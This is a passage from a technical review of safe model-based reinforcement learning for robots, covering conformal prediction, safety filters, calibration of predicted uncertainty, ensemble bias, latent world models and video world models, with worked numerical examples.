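With γ = 0.99, the score ranges from −100 to 100, and a score of 50 corresponds to at least 138 steps.

The trusted region grows in cycles. The software trains the ensemble on an initial data set, trains the filter on rollouts simulated by the ensemble, and then uses a filtered policy to collect more data on the system. The next ensemble has low uncertainty in more states, so the next filter can permit more actions. Many of the filter's practice rollouts start from states where earlier versions failed, and some extra ones start from states in successful trajectories. In the tests, failures increased when both kinds of starting state were removed.

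Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold on two simulated tasks, compared with two established safe learning methods and one method without safety measures. On the cart and pole, where the goal lay far from the initial data, it failed at most once in each of the ten training runs. Its returns matched or exceeded those of the safe methods on both tasks, but the method without safety measures achieved higher returns. On the Walker, a two-legged robot whose state consists of 17 numbers, the trusted region expanded less and the return stagnated, so exploration in high-dimensional systems remains a weakness.

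Dyna-SAuR requires less from the engineer than UPSi does. It needs only an initial data set and a definition of failure, although the filter's design assumes that the dynamics are linear in the action. But it does not guarantee safety on the real system. Safety in the model carries over to the real system only if the model is accurate throughout the trusted region, a condition that *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* checks by experiment.

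### Conformal prediction step by step

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest case for a model that predicts only the mean. Its method, ReCORS, measures the errors in a single deterministic network's rollouts on new trajectories and uses them to set the size of an error region around each prediction.

To find that size, they use conformal prediction, a general statistical method that works with any predictor:

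1. Train the model and then leave it unchanged.
2. Run the robot n more times and record the error of each prediction. These runs are the calibration set.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, multiply n + 1 by 1 − α, and round up. The error at that position in the list is q.
5. For the next run, predict an interval that extends q to either side of the model's output.

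Suppose a robot makes nine calibration stops, and the errors in its predicted stopping distance are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7 and 12 cm. For a miss rate of 20%, (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth-smallest error, 7 cm. If the model predicts that the next stop will take 100 cm, the interval is 93 to 107 cm.

This interval contains the real distance with a probability of at least 80%. If the tenth stop comes from the same process as the other nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It can exceed q only if it ranks ninth or tenth, and the chance of that is 20%. The 80% figure doesn't depend on the errors following a bell curve or on the model being good. A worse model would have larger calibration errors and so a wider interval.

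Stricter limits require more data. For a miss rate of 5%, the position is 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but the list has only nine errors. The engineer would need at least 19 stops for a miss rate of 5% and 99 for 1%.

### From one prediction to a whole trajectory

The errors within one rollout depend on each other, so Ma and colleagues use two methods that treat each trajectory as a single item.

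One method is to calculate a separate error bound, q, for each step and divide the total miss rate among the steps, as planners do with an allowed risk. If a total of 10% is divided equally over 50 steps, each step is allowed 0.2%. With 1,000 calibration trajectories, q is then the second-largest error at each step.

The other is to multiply the error at each step t by a weight w_t and use the largest result as the trajectory's score. If the score is at most q, the error at every step t is at most q/w_t, so smaller weights on later steps allow larger errors there. Ma and colleagues used 100 trajectories to choose the weights and the remaining 900 for calibration. The two versions gave nearly the same results in most tests.

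The safety check itself is simple. Starting from a given state, the software rolls the policy out in the model and draws the error region around each predicted state. If no region touches the forbidden set, the start counts as verified. To allow for having checked only N random starts, the method then calculates a lower bound on the probability that a trajectory is safe:

(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ)

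Here v is the share of starts that the software verified, and δ is the allowed chance that the sample of starts was misleading. Ma and colleagues used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With these values, the bound is only 83% even if all 2,000 starts pass, so it can't rule out failures on up to 17% of trajectories for a policy that never fails. A more useful certificate would need smaller α and δ and more data.

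The proof also requires 90% coverage from every starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees 90% only on average over starting states. If a tenth of trajectories start on ice, the regions could miss all of them and still achieve 90% coverage overall.

The average guarantee is nearly as useful, however. A trajectory can be unsafe only if its start was not verified or its error region missed the real path. If 97% of starts are verified and 90% of trajectories are covered, at least 87% are safe. (This exceeds 83% because it states the 95% confidence in the sample separately instead of multiplying by it.)

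### When the conformal guarantee applies

The guarantee covers both noise and model error, without separating them. It holds up to a stated number of steps, provided the policy, the environment and the distribution of starting states stay the same. The underlying condition is that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order.

A change of policy breaks this condition. Suppose the calibration policy drove slowly and 90% of its errors were below 7 cm. If a new policy drives twice as fast and half of its errors are above 7 cm, the old interval misses half the time, although the model and the robot are the same. Any change to the actions also breaks the condition, so an engineer who adds a safety filter to a verified policy has to calibrate again with the filter running. A planner that searches for plans just inside the old error margins is also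 using a new policy, and it will favour plans whose errors the margins understate.

ReCORS changes its policy throughout training, guided by a second network that approximates the error margins. The certificate comes from a separate calibration of the finished policy. Unlike UPSi, ReCORS doesn't replace unsafe actions during operation. It also doesn't protect the system during calibration, which requires about 1,000 runs with an unverified policy.

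Ma and colleagues tested ReCORS in seven simulated settings, including a cart and pole, lane following, drones and the half-cheetah. On the cart and pole, none of the five comparison methods had a useful safety guarantee beyond 20 steps (one second), whereas ReCORS kept a high guarantee through at least 50 steps. Two of the other methods also achieved long guarantees with drones, but only because the drones learned to stay almost still. Some methods earned more reward than ReCORS in particular settings, but they were always much less safe.

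ReCORS can use a deterministic network only because the calibration runs separately measure how far the real system strays from the prediction, so these results don't show that a mean prediction is enough by itself. Once that error is measured, the mean doesn't have to be exact, because any bias just makes the regions larger.

A deterministic model with calibrated errors gives the same margin at a given step for every starting state, so the margin is wider than necessary on a dry floor and may be too narrow on ice.

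### Predicting safety directly

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, estimate the full distribution of a system's state at a given time without step-by-step rollouts. They assume that a few adjustable numbers, such as the settings of a drone's flight controller, describe each way of controlling the system. The method estimates the distribution from many runs with the same settings. The safety level is the share of that distribution inside the safe region.

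The method estimates the safety level of an untried setting from similar settings it has tried. It also calculates an uncertainty σ, which is larger for settings less like those already tried. It permits a new setting only if the estimate minus βσ is above the required level, where β sets the degree of caution. Among the permitted settings, it tries those with the largest σ because they will provide the most information.

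Suppose the required level is 90% and β is 2. The method permits settings with an estimated safety of 95% and an uncertainty of 1%, because 95 − 2 × 1 = 93. It rejects settings with an estimate of 99% and an uncertainty of 6%, because 99 − 2 × 6 = 87. If nearby trials reduce that uncertainty to 2%, the lower limit rises to 95% and the method can try those settings.

The estimated distribution can represent noise of any shape, while σ accounts for uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. The method's guarantee requires at least one set of controls known to be safe and a way to return the system to its starting conditions. The state's distribution must also change smoothly with the settings and with time, and the engineer must know a limit on how irregular the safety function can be. Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system moving in two dimensions.

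The safety level is the probability of being safe at the riskiest moment. The probability of staying safe for the whole trajectory can be much lower, as it can with a risk limit for each step.

### Barrier functions and CAPSULE

A filter can also work with a prediction of just one step, if the engineer supplies a control barrier function. This is a function h(s) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, such as the distance to a wall. The filter requires

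h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − α) h(s_t)

Here, α sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. With α = 0.2, a robot 1 m from a wall may move at most 20 cm closer in the next step, and a robot 0.5 m away at most 10 cm, so the robot slows down as it approaches.

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) combines this rule with a probabilistic ensemble trained on recorded data. The method subtracts a multiple of the predicted noise from the predicted position before checking the rule. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 cm and the multiple is 2, the robot 1 m from the wall may plan to move at most 14 cm closer. At 25 cm from the wall, the predicted clearance must be at least 26 cm, so the robot has to back away.

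The margin leaves out uncertainty from the model's ignorance, although Narava and colleagues describe it as capturing total uncertainty. Their formula averages the members' predictions and noise levels separately, so disagreement between the predicted means has no effect on the margin. For the five stopping distances between 0.8 and 1.2 m, the filter would use only the noise of 0.2 m. In an unfamiliar state, the members might disagree by a metre without widening the margin. The formula as printed also shifts the state in only one direction, which is cautious for a wall on one side of the robot but optimistic for a wall on the other.

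CAPSULE assumes that the recorded data cover the relevant states well and that the dynamics are linear in the action, which makes each correction quick to compute. If no action satisfies the rule, the filter relaxes the rule with a large penalty instead of stopping the robot. Narava and colleagues report significantly fewer violations than existing methods on simulated robots, with comparable returns.

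### Coverage and hardware

The five methods differ mainly in how they deal with ignorance and in what they need before they can start.

| Method | How it covers noise | How it covers ignorance | What the engineer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPSi | Tube around the nominal plan | Rejects plans where the members disagree too much | A controller that is safe near the start |
| Dyna-SAuR | Random rollouts during training | Treats uncertain states as failures | Initial data and a definition of failure |
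| ReCORS | Measured error region | Same region, for one policy only | Calibration runs with the finished policy |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | Distribution estimated from repeated runs | Lower limit on the safety level | One safe control and a way to reset |
| CAPSULE | Multiple of the predicted noise | Not covered by the margin | Broad recorded data and a barrier function |

None of them was tested on hardware. Frauenknecht and colleagues note that predictive safety filters have succeeded on real systems, but typically with models that engineers derived from physics. On a real robot, the filter would also have to estimate the state from imperfect sensors. Ma and colleagues call their assumption of a fully observed state the most important open problem. An error in the measured position reduces the safety margin even before the model makes a prediction.

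## When is the predicted spread itself wrong?

Risk limits, uncertainty penalties and most safety filters depend on the model's predicted spread, which can be wrong even if the mean is right. Engineers can test the spread as they would a weather forecast, by comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. The model is calibrated if the two match, so that, for example, its 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes.

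### Counting hits at each step

The test uses recorded trajectories held out from training. For each one, the software starts the model in the recorded first state, applies the recorded actions and simulates 1,000 particles. The test can use more particles than a planner because it has no deadline. At each step, the 90% interval runs from the particles' 5th percentile to their 95th. The engineer counts how many real trajectories lie inside their intervals at each step up to the horizon.

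Replaying recorded actions is a fair test only if those actions were fixed in advance. If the robot was steering back towards its path, its recorded corrections fit only the disturbances on that run, so the rollouts have to run the controller itself.

Suppose a model's 90% intervals at step 20 contain 70 of 100 outcomes. A calibrated model would average 90, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3, so the count is 6.7 standard deviations too low. The chance of 70 or fewer is about 1 in 40 million. This calculation requires 100 separate trajectories. If the outcomes instead came from ten steps in each of ten trajectories, and each trajectory's errors persisted throughout, the result would be equivalent to 7 hits out of 10. A calibrated model would get 7 or fewer hits 7% of the time.

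If the real outcomes follow a bell curve around the predicted mean, and the model's 90% intervals contain only 70% of them, the real standard deviation is 1.59 times the predicted one. A plan with a predicted collision risk of 1% then has a real risk of 7%. When the predicted risk is 0.02%, the real risk is 1.3%, about 64 times higher.

Coverage alone doesn't show whether a model is useful. Suppose half of a robot's trips are on dry floors, where its position has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and half are on ice, where it is 0.5 m. Model A predicts both spreads correctly, while model B gives the same interval everywhere.

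| | Interval on dry floor | Interval on ice | Overall coverage | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | ±0.16 m (90% coverage) | ±0.82 m (90%) | 90% | 0.49 m |
| Model B | ±0.64 m (100%) | ±0.64 m (80%) | 90% | 0.64 m |

Model A is sharper, meaning its intervals are narrower on average. An engineer should therefore report interval width beside coverage, and count the hits separately for each kind of floor. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the usual scores for probabilistic forecasts combine calibration and sharpness in one number, so two models with equal scores can differ in both. They argue that calibration matters much more than sharpness for planning.

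### Calibrated at one step, overconfident at fifty

Most training and testing of dynamics models uses single steps. The robot with an unknown drift shows why that isn't enough. Each step adds 0.1 m of fresh noise to its position, and the engineer knows its constant drift only to within 0.02 m per step. Suppose the real drift is 0.02 m per step larger than the ensemble's average. The table gives the share of real runs that fall inside the model's 90% interval.

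| Steps | TS1 | TS∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 84% | 90% |
| 25 | 75% | 91% |
| 50 | 60% | 92% |

Both methods pass the test at step 1, but TS1 fails later because it redraws the drift at every step. A gust of wind that lasts several steps causes the same problem in a model that draws new noise at each step, even if the engineer knows the dynamics perfectly.

### Recalibration

An engineer can often correct a miscalibrated model without retraining it. Malik and colleagues add a correction to the usual cycle of collecting data and planning:

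1. Divide the recorded transitions into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the dynamics model on the training set.
3. For each transition in the calibration set, find the percentile of the predicted distribution at which the real outcome fell.
4. Fit a curve that converts the model's stated percentiles into observed frequencies.
5. Pass all later predictions through this curve.

In the example with 70% coverage, only 85% of outcomes fall below the model's 95th percentile. To find the value that 95% of outcomes actually fall below, the software reads the curve in reverse and uses the model's 99.5th percentile.

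Malik and colleagues added this correction to Chua and colleagues' probabilistic ensemble with distribution sampling and tested it on three simulated control tasks. The corrected version did at least as well as the uncorrected one on all three. On the half-cheetah task, it came close to the best achievable return after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed.

A second test used sales records for 100 products from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. The planner had to order perishable goods without running out or letting them spoil. With the uncorrected model, 1.0% of the goods spoiled and shortages came to 5.4%. With the corrected model, spoilage rose to 2.2% but shortages fell to 2.8%. Total losses fell from 20,506 units to 16,793, or about 18%, although the paper's text reports a 14% improvement.

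These gains are in reward, and the paper's direct evidence of better calibration on the control tasks covers only one-step predictions. The paper also proves that a calibrated model of a finite system gives the correct value for a policy, averaged over the states that the policy visits in the long run. This result is limited because a model that ignores the current state and always predicts the long-run distribution satisfies the theorem, but a planner couldn't use it to choose an action. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that calibration alone does not make a model good. Their correction treats each number in the state separately, so it cannot repair wrong correlations between position and speed.

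An engineer can correct whole rollouts by fitting a separate curve for each step of the horizon. In the drift example, the TS1 interval needs no change at step 1 but has to be 61% wider at step 50. Like conformal prediction, this correction applies only to plans similar to those it was fitted on. If the error came from a wrong wheel size, a widening factor fitted to one-way trips would be far too large for a robot that drives out and back.

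Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, instead train on whole trajectories from the start. An ensemble of recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, forecasts the trajectory. A second network then learns the distribution of the remaining errors, including how they persist over time. The paper reports calibrated outcome probabilities over the full horizon on two simulated tasks, one with a robot arm and one with a drone.

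### Causes of false confidence

The members of an ensemble usually share their data, architecture and loss, so they can share an error too. Disagreement measures only the differences between their predictions. If the five predicted stopping distances from the braking example, which average 1.0 m, are all 0.3 m too short, the disagreement stays the same. The predicted chance of going over the drop at 1.5 m is still 1.9%, although the real chance is about 21%.

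Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, put this missing error into a formula. For a squared-error loss, the expected error of a prediction is

noise variance + variance of the plausible averages + (prediction − best average)²

The "best average" is the mean of all the averages that remain plausible given the data, weighted by their probability. For the five stopping distances, the terms are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.09 m², and the ensemble's estimate includes only the first two. To measure all three, Wizgall and colleagues generated artificial outcomes for 13 real data sets, so that they knew which functions remained plausible. They then tested 17 methods. Most of the epistemic estimates followed the second term more closely than the sum of the second and third, which means these estimates missed the model's bias.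 Two methods based on Gaussian processes came closest to the correct values. The data were ordinary regression tables, not robot trajectories, but the formula does not depend on the type of data.

One source of shared bias is a type of model that can't fit the dynamics. In the earlier example, the robot's stopping distance is half the square of its speed, and the engineer fits a straight line to speeds from 0 to 2 m/s. With plenty of data, lines fitted to resampled data are almost identical, so there is almost no disagreement between them. The errors have a standard deviation of 15 cm, which gives a 90% interval of ±25 cm if its width is the same at all speeds. This interval contains 91% of the outcomes, so the model passes the overall test. But it misses every outcome above 1.91 m/s, where the robot travels further than predicted.

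Hidden variables can also make coverage correct overall but wrong for some cases. Suppose a robot with no load sensor stops after 1.0 m when empty and 1.6 m when loaded, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m in both cases, and carries a load on a tenth of its trips. A model well trained to predict a single bell curve gives a mean of 1.06 m and a 90% interval from 0.72 to 1.40 m. That interval contains 90% of all stops but only 2% of the loaded ones. The engineer can't sort the stops by load without a sensor, but misses that come in runs are a clue, because a loaded robot stays loaded for the whole trip.

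The held-out data may have the same fault. If the wheel sensor reads 5% short in every recording, the model can match the test set and still predict the wrong position for the robot. Only an independent measurement, such as one from a tape measure or an overhead camera, would reveal the error.

Conditions may also change after training. Suppose worn brakes lengthen the average stop from 1.0 m to 1.3 m. The model still receives familiar positions, speeds and commands, so its members still agree, and their 90% interval now contains about 9% of stops. Disagreement can warn of unfamiliar inputs, but not of familiar inputs that now lead to different results. A running count of misses can detect this change if the robot survives the misses. Five misses in a row have a probability of 1 in 100,000 if the model is calibrated and the misses are independent.

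*Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) said that obtaining a dynamics model with a theoretical guarantee of calibration was a challenging open question, especially when conditions change. It used a probabilistic ensemble as a practical approximation.

### The cost of too much spread

A predicted spread that is too wide makes robots slow or useless. Suppose a robot 0.5 m wide drives down the middle of a corridor 1.2 m wide, with 0.35 m to spare on each side. If its sideways position has a true standard deviation of 0.1 m, the chance that it is touching a wall at a given moment is 0.05%. If the model predicts 0.2 m instead, the estimated chance is 8%, and a planner with a 1% limit will keep the robot out. The error may then become permanent, because the robot never collects the data that would narrow the prediction.

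In the supermarket test, Malik and colleagues included a simple rule that always stocked 1.5 times the expected demand. It wasted nearly twice as many goods as the calibrated planner and still ran out more often. The margin was probably too wide for products with steady sales and too narrow for those with erratic sales.

An ensemble's predicted spread can also be too wide because it counts the members' errors twice. Suppose the real noise variance is 0.04 m², and each member's mean is wrong by about 0.2 m, in different directions. If the members still make these errors on the data used to fit their variances, each one learns a variance of 0.08 m², because it treats its own error as noise. The disagreement between members then adds another 0.04 m², for a total of 0.12 m² instead of 0.08 m². Acharya and colleagues designed their method to avoid this. Their second network trains on the gap between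 the recorded trajectory and one member's forecast, and the forecast and correction together have to match the recording.

### Latent rollouts that return to familiar states

All the models so far predict physical quantities such as positions and speeds. A robot that has only a camera needs a different kind of state. A latent dynamics model compresses the images into a few hundred numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how those numbers change. The best-known examples are the Dreamer methods, which train a policy entirely on latent rollouts. Their model is a recurrent state space model (RSSM).

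Researchers have often added ensembles to these models on the assumption that disagreement rises as a rollout goes wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Biased Dreams* and found that it can fail. They used four simulated tasks, which were swinging up a pole on a cart and running or hopping with the cheetah, the hopper and the walker. For each task, they trained two versions of the RSSM, one with continuous latent variables and one with discrete categories, using five random seeds per version and a million steps per model. They measured disagreement as the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence among five extra networks' predictions of the next latent state.

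From each trained model, they chose ten starting states with low disagreement and ten with high. They simulated ten rollouts of 50 steps from each state. A decoder translated the latent states into body positions, and the real simulator executed the same actions from the same start. They measured error as the average difference between the decoded body positions and those from the real simulator.

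The error grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar starts, and it began high from unfamiliar ones but quickly fell to the same low level, even as the error kept growing. When the model received a new image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones.

Suppose a robot stands still 4 m outside the area where it collected its data, but the model wrongly predicts that it halves its distance to the area at each step. The rollout goes from 4 m to 2, 1 and 0.5 m. If the disagreement is always a tenth of the predicted distance, it falls from 0.4 m to 0.05 m while the error rises from 0 to 3.5 m. Each disagreement value is reasonable for the predicted state, but the robot is still 4 m away.

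Berger and colleagues call this pull an attractor. They projected the latent states onto two dimensions and drew the predicted movements as arrows. Rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the main flow of common movements. For comparison, they plotted an ensemble from Infoprop on the half-cheetah, whose state consists of physical quantities. Its rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable instead of returning to familiar motions. Earlier studies of such physical-state models had found that disagreement does indicate a rollout's accumulated error.

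This part of the evidence is weaker than the error measurements. The plots show selected rollouts from the best training run for each task, and the two types of model ran on different versions of the cheetah. Berger and colleagues describe the attractor analysis as qualitative and its results as observations, not definitive findings. They tested only RSSMs, and they suspect that the problem comes from how the RSSM learns its latent states. If so, a better uncertainty estimate would not be enough to fix it.

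The attractor also affects the predicted reward. Over 5,000 rollouts, the models consistently predicted more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions, probably because a trained policy performs well most of the time, so the familiar states are also the rewarding ones. A rollout that should end in a fall can instead end in a smooth run, with little disagreement that the planner could use to detect the error. Rules that stop a rollout when disagreement is high would therefore let it continue. A coverage test on held-out trajectories could still expose the problem, because it compares the rollout with what happened.

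### Noise and ignorance contaminate each other

Even when the total spread is correct, the software may divide it wrongly between noise and ignorance. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a mathematical reason for this in the type of network that Depeweg and colleagues used for the wet-chicken problem. In the simplest case, with one uncertain weight W (for ignorance), a random input z (for noise) and positive values, the output is

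y = W(x + z)

Suppose the output is y = W(x + z), where W is the weight, x is the known input and z is a random input. For any non-zero number C, replacing W with W/C and z with (C − 1)x + Cz gives exactly the same output. For example, if W = 2, x = 1 and z = 0.5, then y = 2 × 1.5 = 3. With C = 0.8, the weight becomes 2.5 and the random input 0.2, so y = 2.5 × 1.2 = 3. Both explanations fit the data equally well. But for a new transition, the software draws a new z from a distribution centred on zero. At z = 0, the correct weight gives 2 and the other gives 2.5, so a model that has learned the wrong weight gets the average prediction wrong as well as the split between weight and random input.

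More data doesn't solve the problem. The training method gives higher scores to explanations with smaller values of z, and the wrong explanation needs smaller values than the true one. Yacoby and colleagues prove that, if the inputs are large enough compared with the noise, some wrong explanation will almost certainly score higher than the true one as the data set grows. In the wrong explanation, z depends on x, although noise in this model should be independent of x. They penalised that dependence during training, which improved both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates on artificial and real data.

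The aleatoric and epistemic estimates of a probabilistic ensemble can be correlated even though the ensemble has no random input. On three regression data sets, *HybridFlow* (2025) found a stronger correlation in networks trained with the Gaussian likelihood or β-NLL than in its own method, which models the noise separately.

The largest study of this problem, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), tested eighteen methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It applied the entropy split to the twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions, including deep ensembles. For all twelve, the two estimates ranked the images in a similar order, with rank correlations from 0.78 to 0.99.

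Some correlation between estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty is legitimate. Ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet, so a model should also have more uncertainty from lack of data about them. Similarly, ice may be both slippery and rare in a robot's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this unavoidable correlation is at most 0.45. Estimates from two separate methods, each suited to one kind of uncertainty, had a correlation of only 0.15.

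*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the estimates of epistemic uncertainty and noise should each follow their own true value and not react when only the other changes. In one comparison, the epistemic estimate, which should not follow noise, had a correlation of 0.985 with the true noise when the network reused features from earlier training, and 0.312 when it learned from scratch. The same formula can therefore work tolerably in one network and fail in another.

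The entropy split can also understate ignorance when every member predicts a lot of noise. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) attributes this criticism to a 2023 paper by Wimmer and colleagues. If one member puts the chance of a wheel slipping at 40% and another at 60%, the epistemic part is only 0.03 bits. If they predict 0% and 20%, the gap is still 20 percentage points, but the epistemic part is 0.11 bits, almost four times as large.

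### When a wrong split matters

A robot that must act immediately under a limit on total risk needs only the total spread for that one step. Over many steps, the split between constant unknown error and independent noise matters a lot, because the constant error builds up faster. In the drift example, the total one-step variance is 0.0104 m². The table shows what TS∞ predicts after 50 steps if the ensemble gets that variance right but divides it differently.

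| Share assigned to ignorance | Variance after 50 steps | Predicted chance of passing a wall 2 m beyond the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 m² | 0.3% |
| 4% (correct) | 1.5 m² | 5.1% |
| 50% | 13.3 m² | 29% |

A wrong split also misdirects data collection and could make a safety filter such as UPSi reject a well-known but noisy route or accept an unknown one.

Which uncertainty estimate is best depends on its use. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) scored methods on detecting unfamiliar images, choosing what to label next, and identifying predictions with a large avoidable error. The ranking on the last task was largely different from the rankings on the other two. An ensemble that works well for choosing experiments may therefore work poorly for deciding when a robot should stop.

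### Video models

Some recent world models predict video instead of a list of numbers. They usually use diffusion, which turns random noise into video in many small steps. Sampling the same model repeatedly gives different videos, but their variety need not match that of real outcomes. Training several such models for an ensemble is rarely practical, since each can have billions of parameters.

*How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) proposes S-QUBED, a method that splits the uncertainty of text-to-video models into two parts. A language model rewrites a vague request as ten detailed ones, and the video model produces ten videos for each. S-QUBED counts the variety among the detailed requests as aleatoric uncertainty and the variety among videos of the same request as epistemic uncertainty. This split would be misleading for a robot. If a detailed request describes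 a coin toss, half the videos should show heads, and the method would count that real randomness as a lack of knowledge.

The paper calls its uncertainty estimates calibrated because videos with higher uncertainty tended to match the real video less well. This tests only the ranking of the estimates, which would stay the same if every uncertainty value were doubled, so the test can't show whether a 90% interval contains 90% of outcomes. The relationship was statistically clear on one data set (99% confidence) and less clear on the other (89.9%).

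*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the test a planner needs. Its method, C3, adds a small network to a video model that predicts what a robot's camera will see after a given series of actions. The network estimates, for each part of each frame, the probability that the error is below a chosen threshold. Training uses a score that is best when these probabilities are correct.

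The calibration test grouped predictions by their stated confidence and compared each group's confidence with its actual accuracy. On DROID, a large collection of robot-arm recordings, the average gap was 7 percentage points and the largest was 17. On 50 new trajectories recorded with a real arm under changed conditions, such as different lighting, unfamiliar objects or a towel attached to the gripper, the average gap was 10 points. With diffusion forcing, which gives each frame its own noise level, the average gap rose to 33 points and the model's confidence was much too low.

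Although calibrated, the model's confidence was only weakly correlated with the size of its error (−0.15 on DROID, where −1 would be perfect). Probabilities can be right on average without distinguishing well between good and bad predictions. Mei and colleagues add that the theoretical guarantee covers only conditions like those in training, and that the model may lose track of uncertain regions in long videos.

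C3 also rates the accuracy of one generated video, which is different from predicting the range of possible futures. A planner needs the probability that the arm will hit something, and it can't calculate that from separate probabilities for thousands of image patches, because the patches' errors depend on each other. To test a video model for planning, an engineer would have to generate many videos for each recorded action sequence and compare the share that show a collision with how often the real arm collided.
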